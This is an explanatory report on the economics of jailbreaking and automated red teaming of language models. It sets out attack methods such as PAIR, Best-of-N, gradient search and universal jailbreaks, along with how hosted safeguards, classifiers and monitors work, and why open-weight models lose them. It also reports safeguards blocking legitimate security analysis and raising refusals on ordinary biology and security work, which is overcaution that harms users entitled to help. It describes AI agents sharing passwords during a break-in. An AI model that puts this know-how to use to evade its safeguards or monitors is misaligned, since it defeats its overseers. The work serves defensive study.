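# The economics of automated red teaming: what it costs to attack and defend AI models

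## Jailbreaks, automated red teaming and the costs involved

Automated red teaming uses software, usually another AI model, to search for inputs that make an AI model break its safety rules. Developers do it before and after they release a model, to find weaknesses they can repair. People who want help that those rules forbid can run the same kind of search, so the price of a successful attack matters to both sides. A developer can use that price to judge roughly which attackers its defences will stop, how much testing is enough, and what it risks by publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

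The AI models in this report are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway, and the model under attack is called the target model. Red teaming is the wider practice of attacking a system to improve it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes it as probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or by machine, and then updating the model to avoid them.

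### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas a prompt injection usually comes from someone else, who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user or operator. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to developers who combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt. Current language models enforce no security boundary between the two.

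Sources differ on how jailbreaking and prompt injection are related. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review since extended to 2026, lists prompt injection as one strategy for jailbreaking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for the two, but also uses the term "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the operator's instructions. The distinction is useful in a study of costs because the attackers need different things. Someone jailbreaking a hosted model needs an account, which the developer can close. Someone who injects a prompt by planting text on a web page needs no account for the final attack, though they may need one to rehearse it, but they do have to get the text in front of a model.

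### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than a single success

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, gives three reasons to worry about these attacks in particular. Non-experts cannot check a doubtful answer, so they need a method that works reliably. Making a weapon takes many steps, so they need answers to nearly all their questions. They also need specific instructions, and a single lucky success may yield only general knowledge.

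OpenAI similarly argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns between user and model, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model's performance degrades and the attacker's cost "increases exponentially". Whether the cost grows exponentially depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a refusal. Suppose a job has 50 steps and each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of success. If the attacker can retry a refused step, the job takes about 56 attempts on average. If every refusal sends the attacker back to the beginning, it takes about 1,900, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the job. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between, because a refused user can often rephrase but a banned user has to start again with a new account.

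A universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty by shifting the expense to a fixed cost, *F*, which the attacker pays once to develop it. Each use then adds a marginal cost, *m*, which can be very small. The average cost over *n* uses is *F*/*n* + *m*. Someone who copies a published jailbreak doesn't pay *F*.

Researchers define "universal" jailbreaks differently. Sharma and colleagues required their testers to get answers to all ten questions in a set, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts an attack as universal if it works on at least 75% of the test requests in one domain. Comparing different teams' counts of universal jailbreaks therefore tells us little.

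### The layers of safeguards, and what a download leaves behind

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers, and users reach the models through an app or a programming interface. This lets the company put several barriers between a request and a harmful answer. For GPT-5.6, a family of three models from July 2026, OpenAI describes these:

- Refusal training changes the model itself, so that it declines harmful requests.
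- On two of the three models, activation classifiers read the internal values that the model computes as it writes. (A classifier is a separate model that flags or blocks harmful material.) When they find a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the reply while a further check decides whether to block it.
- A monitor with two tiers scans every conversation. A fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model judges those and blocks the dangerous replies.
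- Automated systems and sometimes staff review accounts that show a pattern of misuse, and can restrict or ban them.
- Trusted-access programmes reserve the most sensitive abilities for users whom the company has vetted.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, refusal training is the only one of its safeguards that comes with the weights. The developer's classifiers, monitoring and bans work only on its own servers. A business that hosts the model can add its own classifiers, but a person who wants harmful output has no reason to. The downloader also gets white-box access, meaning they can see the weights and internal values, while a customer of a hosted model has black-box access and sees only replies. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker with the weights can interfere directly with how the model generates text. Further training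 can also weaken the refusals, sometimes by accident, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

One of OpenAI's own tests suggests how much the outer layers can matter. Its automated red teaming found a universal jailbreak, which the company then tried on CyberGym, a set of realistic cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the model's own training was stopping very little of this work. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. However, this result covers only one attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would, found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing.

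Refusal training can improve too. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What each side pays

An attacker's bill has several parts, and a change of method often just moves the expense from one part to another:

- Labour is the time people spend devising attacks and adapting them when they stop working. It makes up most of the cost of a handmade jailbreak.
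- Queries are the attempts sent to the target. A hosted model's provider charges for them, and each leaves a record.
- Computing covers the attacker's own hardware or rented chips, whether to run a model that writes attacks or to search for weaknesses in a downloaded one.
- Accounts cost money and trouble to replace after a ban, more so where the provider checks identities.
- The risk of being caught is hard to price, and weighs more on someone with a lot to lose.

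Some jailbreaks also make the model worse at the task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the Anthropic paper, reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Defenders probably should not count on this effect. The CyberGym jailbreak barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's performance, and Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which the penalty disappears as models become more capable.

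The simplest measure of what an attack costs is the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the attack success rate (ASR). Some researchers use ASR to mean the share of attempts that work, while others use it to mean the share of harmful requests on which the attack eventually works. The difference matters because an attack that works on only 1% of attempts may still get an answer to every request if the attacker can afford to keep trying.

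The defender first pays for testing. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip in its automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The defender then pays to train both the model's refusals and the classifiers, and has to repeat some of that training when new attacks appear.

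Classifiers are a continuing expense because they have to run on honest traffic as well as on attacks. Those that Sharma and colleagues proposed for real use added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Later designs add much less, partly because a light classifier can screen everything and pass on only the suspicious exchanges. But new kinds of monitoring keep adding costs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "significant compute cost" for a system that checks whether the model itself is taking unauthorised actions.

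The last drawback mostly affects users. A safeguard that blocks more attacks tends to block more legitimate work, such as a biologist's question about a toxin or a security team's test of its own network. Sharma and colleagues measured an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic, or 38 more in every 10,000. Cunningham and colleagues' newer system lowered the rate to 5 in 10,000. These rates are averages over all users, and people who work in biology or security presumably get far more refusals than average. OpenAI concedes that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

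### From hired testers to attacker models, 2022 to 2023

Early red teaming of language models relied on paid workers. Ganguli and colleagues, also at Anthropic, recruited 324 US crowdworkers and collected 38,961 attacks. Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, the whole collection would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, or under $2 an attempt. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew larger, while plain models of the same sizes did not.

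Earlier the same year, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had tried to avoid paying human testers by having one language model write test questions for another. They argued that the expense of human testers limits both the number and the variety of tests. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies from a chatbot made by the AI company DeepMind, a rate of 3.7%, or one for every 27 questions. They then trained the question-writing model on its successes, making it what researchers would now call a trained attack generator, and the rate rose above 40%. But the questions became much less varied, with 78% containing the same word. The chatbot was also an easy target, since it had only a written prompt to guide its behavior.

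The next step was to find jailbreaks by computation instead of human ingenuity. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for attacks using gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would shift the model's output. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, so the team searched on small open-weight models and then tried the attacks on closed ones. The attacks worked on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on 2.1% of requests to Claude.

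Later in 2023, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues) introduced PAIR, an attack method that needs neither access to the target's weights nor training. PAIR instructs an ordinary language model, called the attacker, to write attacks and revise them based on the target's replies. It made at most 90 queries per harmful request, while the gradient search made about 256,000. Against Vicuna, a small open-weight model, a successful attack took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents. Comparing query counts slightly overstates PAIR's advantage, because the gradient search queries a copy of a model on the attacker's own machine, where no provider charges for the queries or logs them.

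Chao and colleagues report the average number of queries for successful runs, but an attacker also pays for failed runs. The last column below counts each failed run at its full 90 queries.

| Target model | Harmful requests on which PAIR worked | Queries per successful run | Queries per success, counting failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | about 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | about 57 |
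| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | about 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | about 121 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | no success in 9,000 |

Claude Instant is about 24 times as expensive to attack as GPT-4 when failed attempts are counted, though it looks cheaper by the published measure, which leaves them out. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, so its resistance holds only against attackers who use prompts and don't modify the weights.

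One question for the evidence since then is whether attacks have become cheaper. Prices from different years are not enough to show this, because the standard for a successful attack has changed. Chao and colleagues cut replies off at 150 tokens, around a hundred words, and used a classifier to decide whether the content was harmful. That is a much lower standard than detailed answers to most of the questions in a weapons project. A fair comparison would hold the standard fixed and separate old models from the newest ones, since the same method can become cheap against old models while the newest get harder to break.

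The success and cost of an attack also depend on the target model. In 2023, the same attack on the same budget ranged from nearly always working to never working. Large differences remained in the summer of 2026, when the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the flagship models that Timm and colleagues tested.

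## Economic models of attack and defence

The cost per success can be calculated for a whole set of harmful requests as well as for single attempts. If a team spends an average of *b* on each of *N* requests and the attack works on a fraction ASR of them, it spends *Nb* for *N* × ASR successes. The cost per success is therefore *b*/ASR, regardless of *N*.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *TRACE* to measure a defence. They trained a small open-weight model to check the whole conversation for signs of manipulation before each reply. Their "Defense Robustness Index" is the cost per success against the defended model divided by the cost per success against the undefended one, so an index of 10 means that the defence made each success ten times as expensive. Across seven automated attacks, the index ranged from 3.1 to 122.

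The figure of 122 is uncertain because it depends on very few successful attacks. It comes from an attack whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, which is two of the 120 requests in the test. An earlier version of the defence allowed three successes and scored 83. The index also compares effort in turns, attempts or iterations, not dollars. PAIR's attack on Vicuna in 2023 cost less than three cents, and 122 times that is still under $4.

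The index also does not measure how often a model refuses honest users, so a developer could get an excellent score by refusing nearly everything. Miah and colleagues trained a variant with a simpler reward and without examples of sensitive but harmless conversations. One attack succeeded 0.8% of the time against this variant, compared with 20.8% against the full version, but the variant refused 36.7% of harmless prompts in one test, compared with 7.0% for the full version.

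The cost per success can also depend on when testers give up on a request, if some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of all requests succeed on the first attempt and the other half never do. Testers who allow ten attempts per request will report 11 attempts per success, and testers who allow a hundred will report 101. An attacker who tries each request only once needs two attempts per success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the limit wouldn't affect the cost per success, because stopping early would reduce spending and successes in proportion.

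To avoid averaging over attacks that never succeed, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, record how many attack plans it takes to get the first jailbreak, and treat that number as infinite if no plan works. They then add up the share of requests broken within one plan, within two, and so on up to a limit. With a limit of ten plans, an AI model that gives way on half of the requests scores 5 if all its failures come on the first plan, and 0.5 if they all come on the tenth. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a milder correction, in which a success that uses the whole budget still scores 0.8 out of 1. Scores like these help rank AI models, but they don't measure what an attacker would pay.

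### Fixed costs, reuse and publication

These measures also leave out the cost of inventing the attack. An attacker's fixed cost has two parts. Development produces a method that works at all, and search applies the method to a particular target until it yields a usable jailbreak. Adding both to the cost per success gives:

average cost per harmful answer = (development + search) / uses + price per attempt / success rate

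In an example with invented numbers, development costs $60,000, the search costs $300, and the attacker uses the jailbreak to get 1,000 answers. Each attempt costs $0.02, and half of them work. Each answer therefore costs $60.30 in fixed costs and $0.04 in attempts, for a total of $60.34. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|
| No change | $60.34 |
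| Attempts become free | $60.30 |
| The attacker uses the jailbreak 10,000 times | $6.07 |
| Someone else publishes the method | $0.34 |
| Someone else publishes a finished jailbreak | $0.04 |

Publication of the method saves the attacker $60 per answer, compared with four cents from free queries. Once a researcher has spent the $60,000 and published a paper, no later attacker has to spend it again. This is one reason falling prices for AI models may affect the cost of attacks less than what people publish.

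The same arithmetic shows how a robustness index can mislead. Suppose a defence cuts the success rate from one half to one in twenty, so each success takes ten times as many attempts, while the search still costs $300. Someone with a finished jailbreak now pays $0.40 per success instead of $0.04, a tenfold increase. Someone with the published method pays $0.70 instead of $0.34. The original developer of the attack pays $60.70, an increase of 0.6%. In practice the defence would probably make the search more expensive too, and that might be its most useful effect.

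The number of uses depends partly on how soon the target's developer notices the jailbreak and repairs the weakness. If that happens after 50 uses, the original attacker has paid about $1,206 per answer. An attacker using the published method has paid about $6 per answer, and can run another $300 search unless the repair also blocks the method. Publication can speed up the repair, since the developer can read the same paper. But a jailbreak for a downloaded open-weight model keeps working indefinitely.

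Published prices usually cover only part of this cost. For instance, the dollar figures from Timm and colleagues are the expected cost of testing a ready-made pool of candidate jailbreaks until one proves universal, and they exclude the cost of developing those candidates.

### When an attack is worth its price

An attacker who acts rationally goes ahead if the answers are worth more than they cost. The cost should include the risk of getting caught, which arises on every attempt and not only on those that work. The break-even condition is therefore:

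value per answer > (development + search) / uses + (price per attempt + chance of being caught × loss if caught) / success rate

Suppose, in the same invented example, that each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ban and that a new account costs $200 in money and trouble. The ban risk adds $0.20 to each attempt, ten times the price of the query itself, and raises the cost per answer from $0.34 to $0.74 for someone using the published method. An attacker who fears prosecution might value that loss at $1 million, in which case even a one-in-a-million chance of prosecution per attempt adds $2 per answer. Safeguards that refuse more often increase these expected losses, because the attacker has to make more attempts and leaves more records. The risk is much smaller with a downloaded model.

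An attacker may be unable to raise the money for an attack that would be worth the price. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a novice with less than $30,000, and measures the attacker's effort in time. Its "safeguard evasion cost" curve relates the time someone spends getting round the safeguards to the number of requests they get answered, and its "willingness to pay" distribution describes how long novices would spend on the whole project. In the invented example, this novice could not pay $60,000 for development but could easily pay $300 for a search, so publication changes who can attack as well as what they pay.

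The condition applies best to criminals who want money. Someone who wants to kill many people may value success so highly that no realistic price per answer would deter them. Such an attacker is limited by money, skill and patience, and safeguards help by requiring more of each.

### Why lower costs bring in smaller targets

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues apply similar reasoning to criminals who use AI models to break into computers. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw. Its value to the criminal is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

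The cost of an exploit doesn't fall in proportion to the program's number of users. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so human attackers concentrate on popular software. The smallest number of victims that makes an attack worthwhile is the cost of the exploit divided by the profit per victim. If each victim yields $10, an exploit that costs $50,000 needs 5,000 victims, and one that costs $500 needs only 50. Cheaper attacks therefore expose programs that were previously safe because too few people used them.

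Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code and reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They judged this not yet profitable, because companies with millions of users were paying an average of only $501 for reports of similar flaws. But they expected prices to fall, and noted that GPT-4o mini already found passwords in emails more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

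One of their experiments also suggests that an imperfect jailbreak may be enough for some tasks. They asked an AI model to find social security numbers in 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which required a simple jailbreak. The model still refused on 1,067 images, about 1.3%, and the researchers didn't bother with a better jailbreak. A criminal searching stolen files could accept the same loss, but in a weapons project a single missing step can spoil the rest.

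Prices did fall, and a year later the blogger lucavauda returns to the equation in *Failure got cheap* (2026), arguing that the choice of target now matters less than the number of attempts an attacker can afford. The essay cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD over about 1,000 runs for under $20,000, or about $20 a run. If each run has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs succeeds is 63%.

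Real attempts aren't independent, though. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents left each other messages containing passwords and techniques, so later attempts started from a better position. The average cost per success is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the next one. Lucavauda also points out that an attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each step, so if one step is impossible, no number of attempts will help.

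### Paying for the cheapest adequate model

So far the attacker has had to use one particular AI model. In practice an attacker can choose from many, and will pick the cheapest one that is good enough for the job, counting the cost of the jailbreak. Suppose it costs $10,000 to jailbreak the strongest model, $400 to jailbreak a rival, and $5 to remove the refusals from an open-weight model (these numbers are also invented). For a job that all three can do, the attacker pays $5. If the developer of the strongest model improves its safeguards until a jailbreak costs $100,000, the attacker still pays $5.

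The better safeguards matter only for tasks that the other two models can't do. The benefit of protecting one strong model therefore depends on how far ahead it is, and lasts only until a cheaper model catches up. If the lead is small, even excellent safeguards may do little to reduce overall harm, though they still keep the developer's own model from contributing to it.

People do switch models in this way, including people with good intentions. According to lucavauda, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude models to investigate the July break-in, but the safeguards treated analysing an attack as carrying one out, so the staff moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

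A substitute may not be good enough for harder jobs. The same essay reports a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes of AI agents attempting a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that a hosted model can be worth jailbreaking even for someone who has the same weights, because the provider may have much faster hardware and better tools.

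### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Automation makes it cheaper for both attackers and developers to search for vulnerabilities. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study who gains when both sides invest more. They use a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for any level of investment by each side.

Their most relevant case is the search for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and repairs *D*, each at random, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days. If both sides find the same number, *x*, this becomes *x*(1 − *x*/*N*). With ten flaws, the attacker has 1.6 zero-days when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 again when each finds eight,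 and none when each finds all ten. Extra investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together sufficient for this pattern, and jailbreaks don't clearly meet all of them.

Two of the conditions seem to hold. The first is that, at modest levels of investment, attackers can find gaps that the defender has missed. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cyber testing of GPT-5.6. The second is that an attack fails if every route fails and at least partly succeeds if any route works. One universal jailbreak is enough for the attacker, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. If there are 1,000 possible jailbreaks and each side finds the same number at random, the attacker can expect to have at least one unrepaired jailbreak until the defender has found 999.

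The defender must also be able to close a route completely with enough effort. This is plausible for hosted models (OpenAI's repairs eventually stopped the CyberGym jailbreak), but not for downloaded ones.

The most doubtful condition is saturation, which means that a defender who spends enough can cover every route. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as a case where this probably fails. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. Similarly, a classifier that catches 99% of attacks lets through 100 in 10,000. If a single success gives the attacker a reusable jailbreak, that is poor protection unless the provider bans the account long before the ten-thousandth attempt.

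Whether defenders can approach saturation depends largely on how many different ideas lie behind successful jailbreaks. Millions of wordings may rely on a few dozen tricks, and a developer may be able to deal with that many. Timm and colleagues allow for shared tricks by discounting near-duplicates, so that ten versions of one idea count as about one vulnerability. If both sides run the same public search tools, they will also tend to find the same jailbreaks, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this kind of overlap favours the defender.

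Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day calculation, however, assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. They say that better search tools would decisively favour defence only if defenders found most flaws faster than new ones appeared. AI developers release new models every few months, and each may have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked. The calculation also has a single round, whereas a developer does much of its searching before release and attackers can keep searching for as long as the model is available. Defenders of hosted models may therefore eventually gain the advantage, but the theory does not guarantee it.

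### How much a defender should spend

The best-known answer to this in information security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model a firm faces a potential loss *L*, already weighted by the chance that someone attacks, and an attack succeeds with probability *v*. With no further spending the expected loss is *vL*. If the firm spends *z*, the probability of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the net benefit is:

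[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. For example, suppose that an attack would certainly succeed without protection, that the loss *L* from a successful attack is $400,000, and that spending *z* dollars divides the chance of success by 1 + *z*/100,000. The firm should then spend $100,000, which halves the expected loss to $200,000, because any further dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

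In this example the firm spends 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of the function *S*, the best amount to spend is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Mathematicians have since extended the result to many other functions. But *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later account of the model, notes that others have constructed cases in which the 37% rule fails.

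The 37% figure is an unreliable guide to what a developer should spend on preventing jailbreaks, because several of the assumptions behind it are wrong for this problem. The most serious is that the firm bears the loss. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to rob a hospital, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients. *Investing in Cybersecurity* adds such outside losses to the firm's own and finds that the best level of spending is higher for society than for the firm. If a developer expects to lose $1 million itself while others lose $9 million, counting everyone's losses raises the ceiling on spending from about $370,000 to $3.7 million.

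Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses. They assume that the firm cares only about the average outcome, which they say is unrealistic when the loss could be immense. A pandemic made with an AI model's help would be such a loss, and a cautious society would pay more to avoid it than one that cared only about the average outcome.

The model assumes that the chance of an attack stays the same however much the firm spends on defence. But people who want to misuse AI respond to how much money and effort an attack takes. A developer that improves its safeguards may send attackers to a competitor, which protects the developer's reputation but not the victims. A published jailbreak can also make attacks easier and sharply increase the number of attackers.

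Gordon and Loeb also assume that each dollar spent on security does less good than the one before, which may not hold for universal jailbreaks. A developer that repairs nine out of ten still leaves attackers one that works, so most of the benefit could come from repairing the tenth. A developer that judged its spending by the early results might then stop too soon. Developers must also spend heavily on building a classifier before it blocks anything, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that such fixed costs raise the share of the expected loss that is worth spending.

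Another of their results may carry over better than the 37% rule. In one of the two families, the firm should spend nothing on information that is either very safe or very exposed. With one set of numbers, protection is worthwhile only if the initial chance of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%. Above that range, each dollar reduces the risk too little to pay for itself. If attackers can cheaply strip the refusals from an open-weight model, extra refusal training for that model may not pay for itself either, and the developer would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

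## Controlled comparisons of search methods

The formulas in the previous section require experiments to measure how much searching an attack takes and how often its attempts succeed. Researchers have measured success rates for dozens of methods, but different methods use different resources, and most papers give far more detail about success than about the resources used.

### What each family of methods uses up

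Gradient search, which Zou and colleagues used in 2023, needs a lot of computing and access to the weights of the target or a similar model. *The Trojan Example* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) mentions thousands of GPU-hours for attacks of this kind but doesn't show where the number comes from. The attacks also tend to read as gibberish, and *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) notes that filters can detect this.

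Repeated sampling needs almost no preparation. Software sends many randomly altered versions of a request until one works, so nearly all the expense comes from queries.

Iterative rewriting, the approach behind PAIR, usually takes fewer queries, but the attacker also has to run the attacker model and often a judge, a further model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. (The next section looks at how much the choice of attacker model matters.)

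An attacker who chooses among known jailbreaks uses a library that others paid to develop, but still has to find out which entries work on the target.

| Family | Access needed | Main expense | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights of the target or a similar model | Computing | Few, once the attack is finished |
| Repeated sampling | Replies only | Queries | Up to thousands per request |
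| Iterative rewriting | Replies only | Attacker model and judge | Usually under 100 per request |
| Choosing among known jailbreaks | Replies only | A library and a trial run | Thousands in the trial, then a few per request |

### How success grows with the number of attempts

The best-studied form of repeated sampling is Best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts allowed per request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave way on 0.6% of them when asked once in plain words, on 41% within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. For this and other models, success roughly followed a power law:

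−ln(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

ASR is the share of requests on which at least one of the *N* attempts works, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant *a* reflects how well the model resists a single attempt, and *b* reflects how quickly ASR rises as *N* increases.

The two results for Claude are enough to solve for both constants. The left-hand side is 0.892 at 100 attempts and 0.248 at 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in attempts divides it by 3.59. That makes *b* about 0.277 and *a* about 3.20. As a check, the formula gives 75% at 6,000 attempts, where the paper reports 74%. (The paper also gives 68% for Claude and 56% for GPT-4o at 500 attempts. Both models fit their curves well if those two figures are swapped, and badly if they aren't.)

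The attack succeeds on half of the requests within about 250 attempts. Extrapolating to 100,000 attempts gives a success rate of 88%, and reaching 95% would take about 3 million. The last few requests are therefore very expensive to break.

Hughes and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the result at 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

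"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" found that a successful prompt, sent again, worked only about 20% of the time. An attacker would therefore need about five tries on average to get the same answer again, and each new request needs a new search. Best-of-N thus has a very low fixed cost but a high marginal cost, the reverse of a universal jailbreak.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain why the curve has this shape. Suppose each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt. The easy requests fall early and leave behind those whose chance is close to zero, so progress slows even though no request has become any harder. Their method, SABER, describes the spread of these chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If testers have measured the success rate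 at *n* attempts, the forecast for a larger number *N* is:

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(*n*)] × (*n*/*N*)^α

A small α means that many requests have a very low chance of success on each attempt, so the success rate rises slowly with extra attempts. The two Claude results imply an α of about 0.21, and the formula then gives 87% at 100,000 attempts, almost the same as the power law. SABER mainly reduced the number of queries needed for a forecast. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. For a set of 159 requests, that means 15,900 queries instead of 159,000.

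Later papers give reasons to be careful with long extrapolations. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had seen the curve switch to a faster, exponential form at very large *N*, and it attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. This is plausible because once *N* is large enough to give attacks a real chance against the hardest of 159 requests, the remaining failures disappear quickly. A bigger set would contain harder requests.

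*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that *N* attempts are worth counting only if they differ. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, trying that prompt again is wasted effort.

All of these curves also assume that the provider never bans the attacker.

### Why published success rates don't compare costs

Two careful teams can report very different success rates for the same attack. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reported that PAIR worked on 77% of the requests in JailbreakBench, another public test set, when the target was GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues got 37% with the same attack, requests and target, and a version of the same small attacker model. The budgets were close, at 100 and 90 queries per request, but one team ran a single chain of up to 100 revisions and the other ran 30 chains of three. The teams also used different judges.

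The choice of judge alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Liu and colleagues scored one older attack on GPT-4o at 77% when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and at 12% when people read the replies. Many of the replies miscounted as successes were harmless historical descriptions. For the same spending, the cost per success is more than six times higher using the 12% figure.

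Papers also differ in how many attempts they allow per request. One may allow five and another 10,000, so a method may look better only because it had more tries. Feng and colleagues show that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N began behind a rival method, ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

### The same number of queries for every method

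He and colleagues tried to equalize budgets by giving 11 attacks the same limit of 100 queries per request, on 200 HarmBench requests and five target models. Every reply counted towards the limit, including refusals and replies from warm-up runs. All seven methods that need an attacker model used the same small one, and a single classifier judged the results.

Rankings depended heavily on the query limit. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, a tree-search method called TAP beat Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% when each had five queries. With 100 queries, Best-of-N beat TAP by 96.0% to 91.5%.

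The paper also reports the average number of queries that each method used per request. Dividing this by the success rate gives the queries per success, with failures included:

| Method | Success within 100 queries, average of five targets | Queries per success | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 4 | Yes |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 52 | No |
| TAP | 70.3% | 57 | Yes |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 79 | Yes |
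| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 290 | Yes |

Best-of-N, which does little more than try repeatedly, beat six of the seven methods that use an attacker model. Eight manually written prompts did better still, with a 90.7% success rate and no more than eight queries per request. But the query count leaves out the labour of writing those prompts, which accounts for most of their cost. He et al. acknowledge this and say that their measure also omits tokens and prices.

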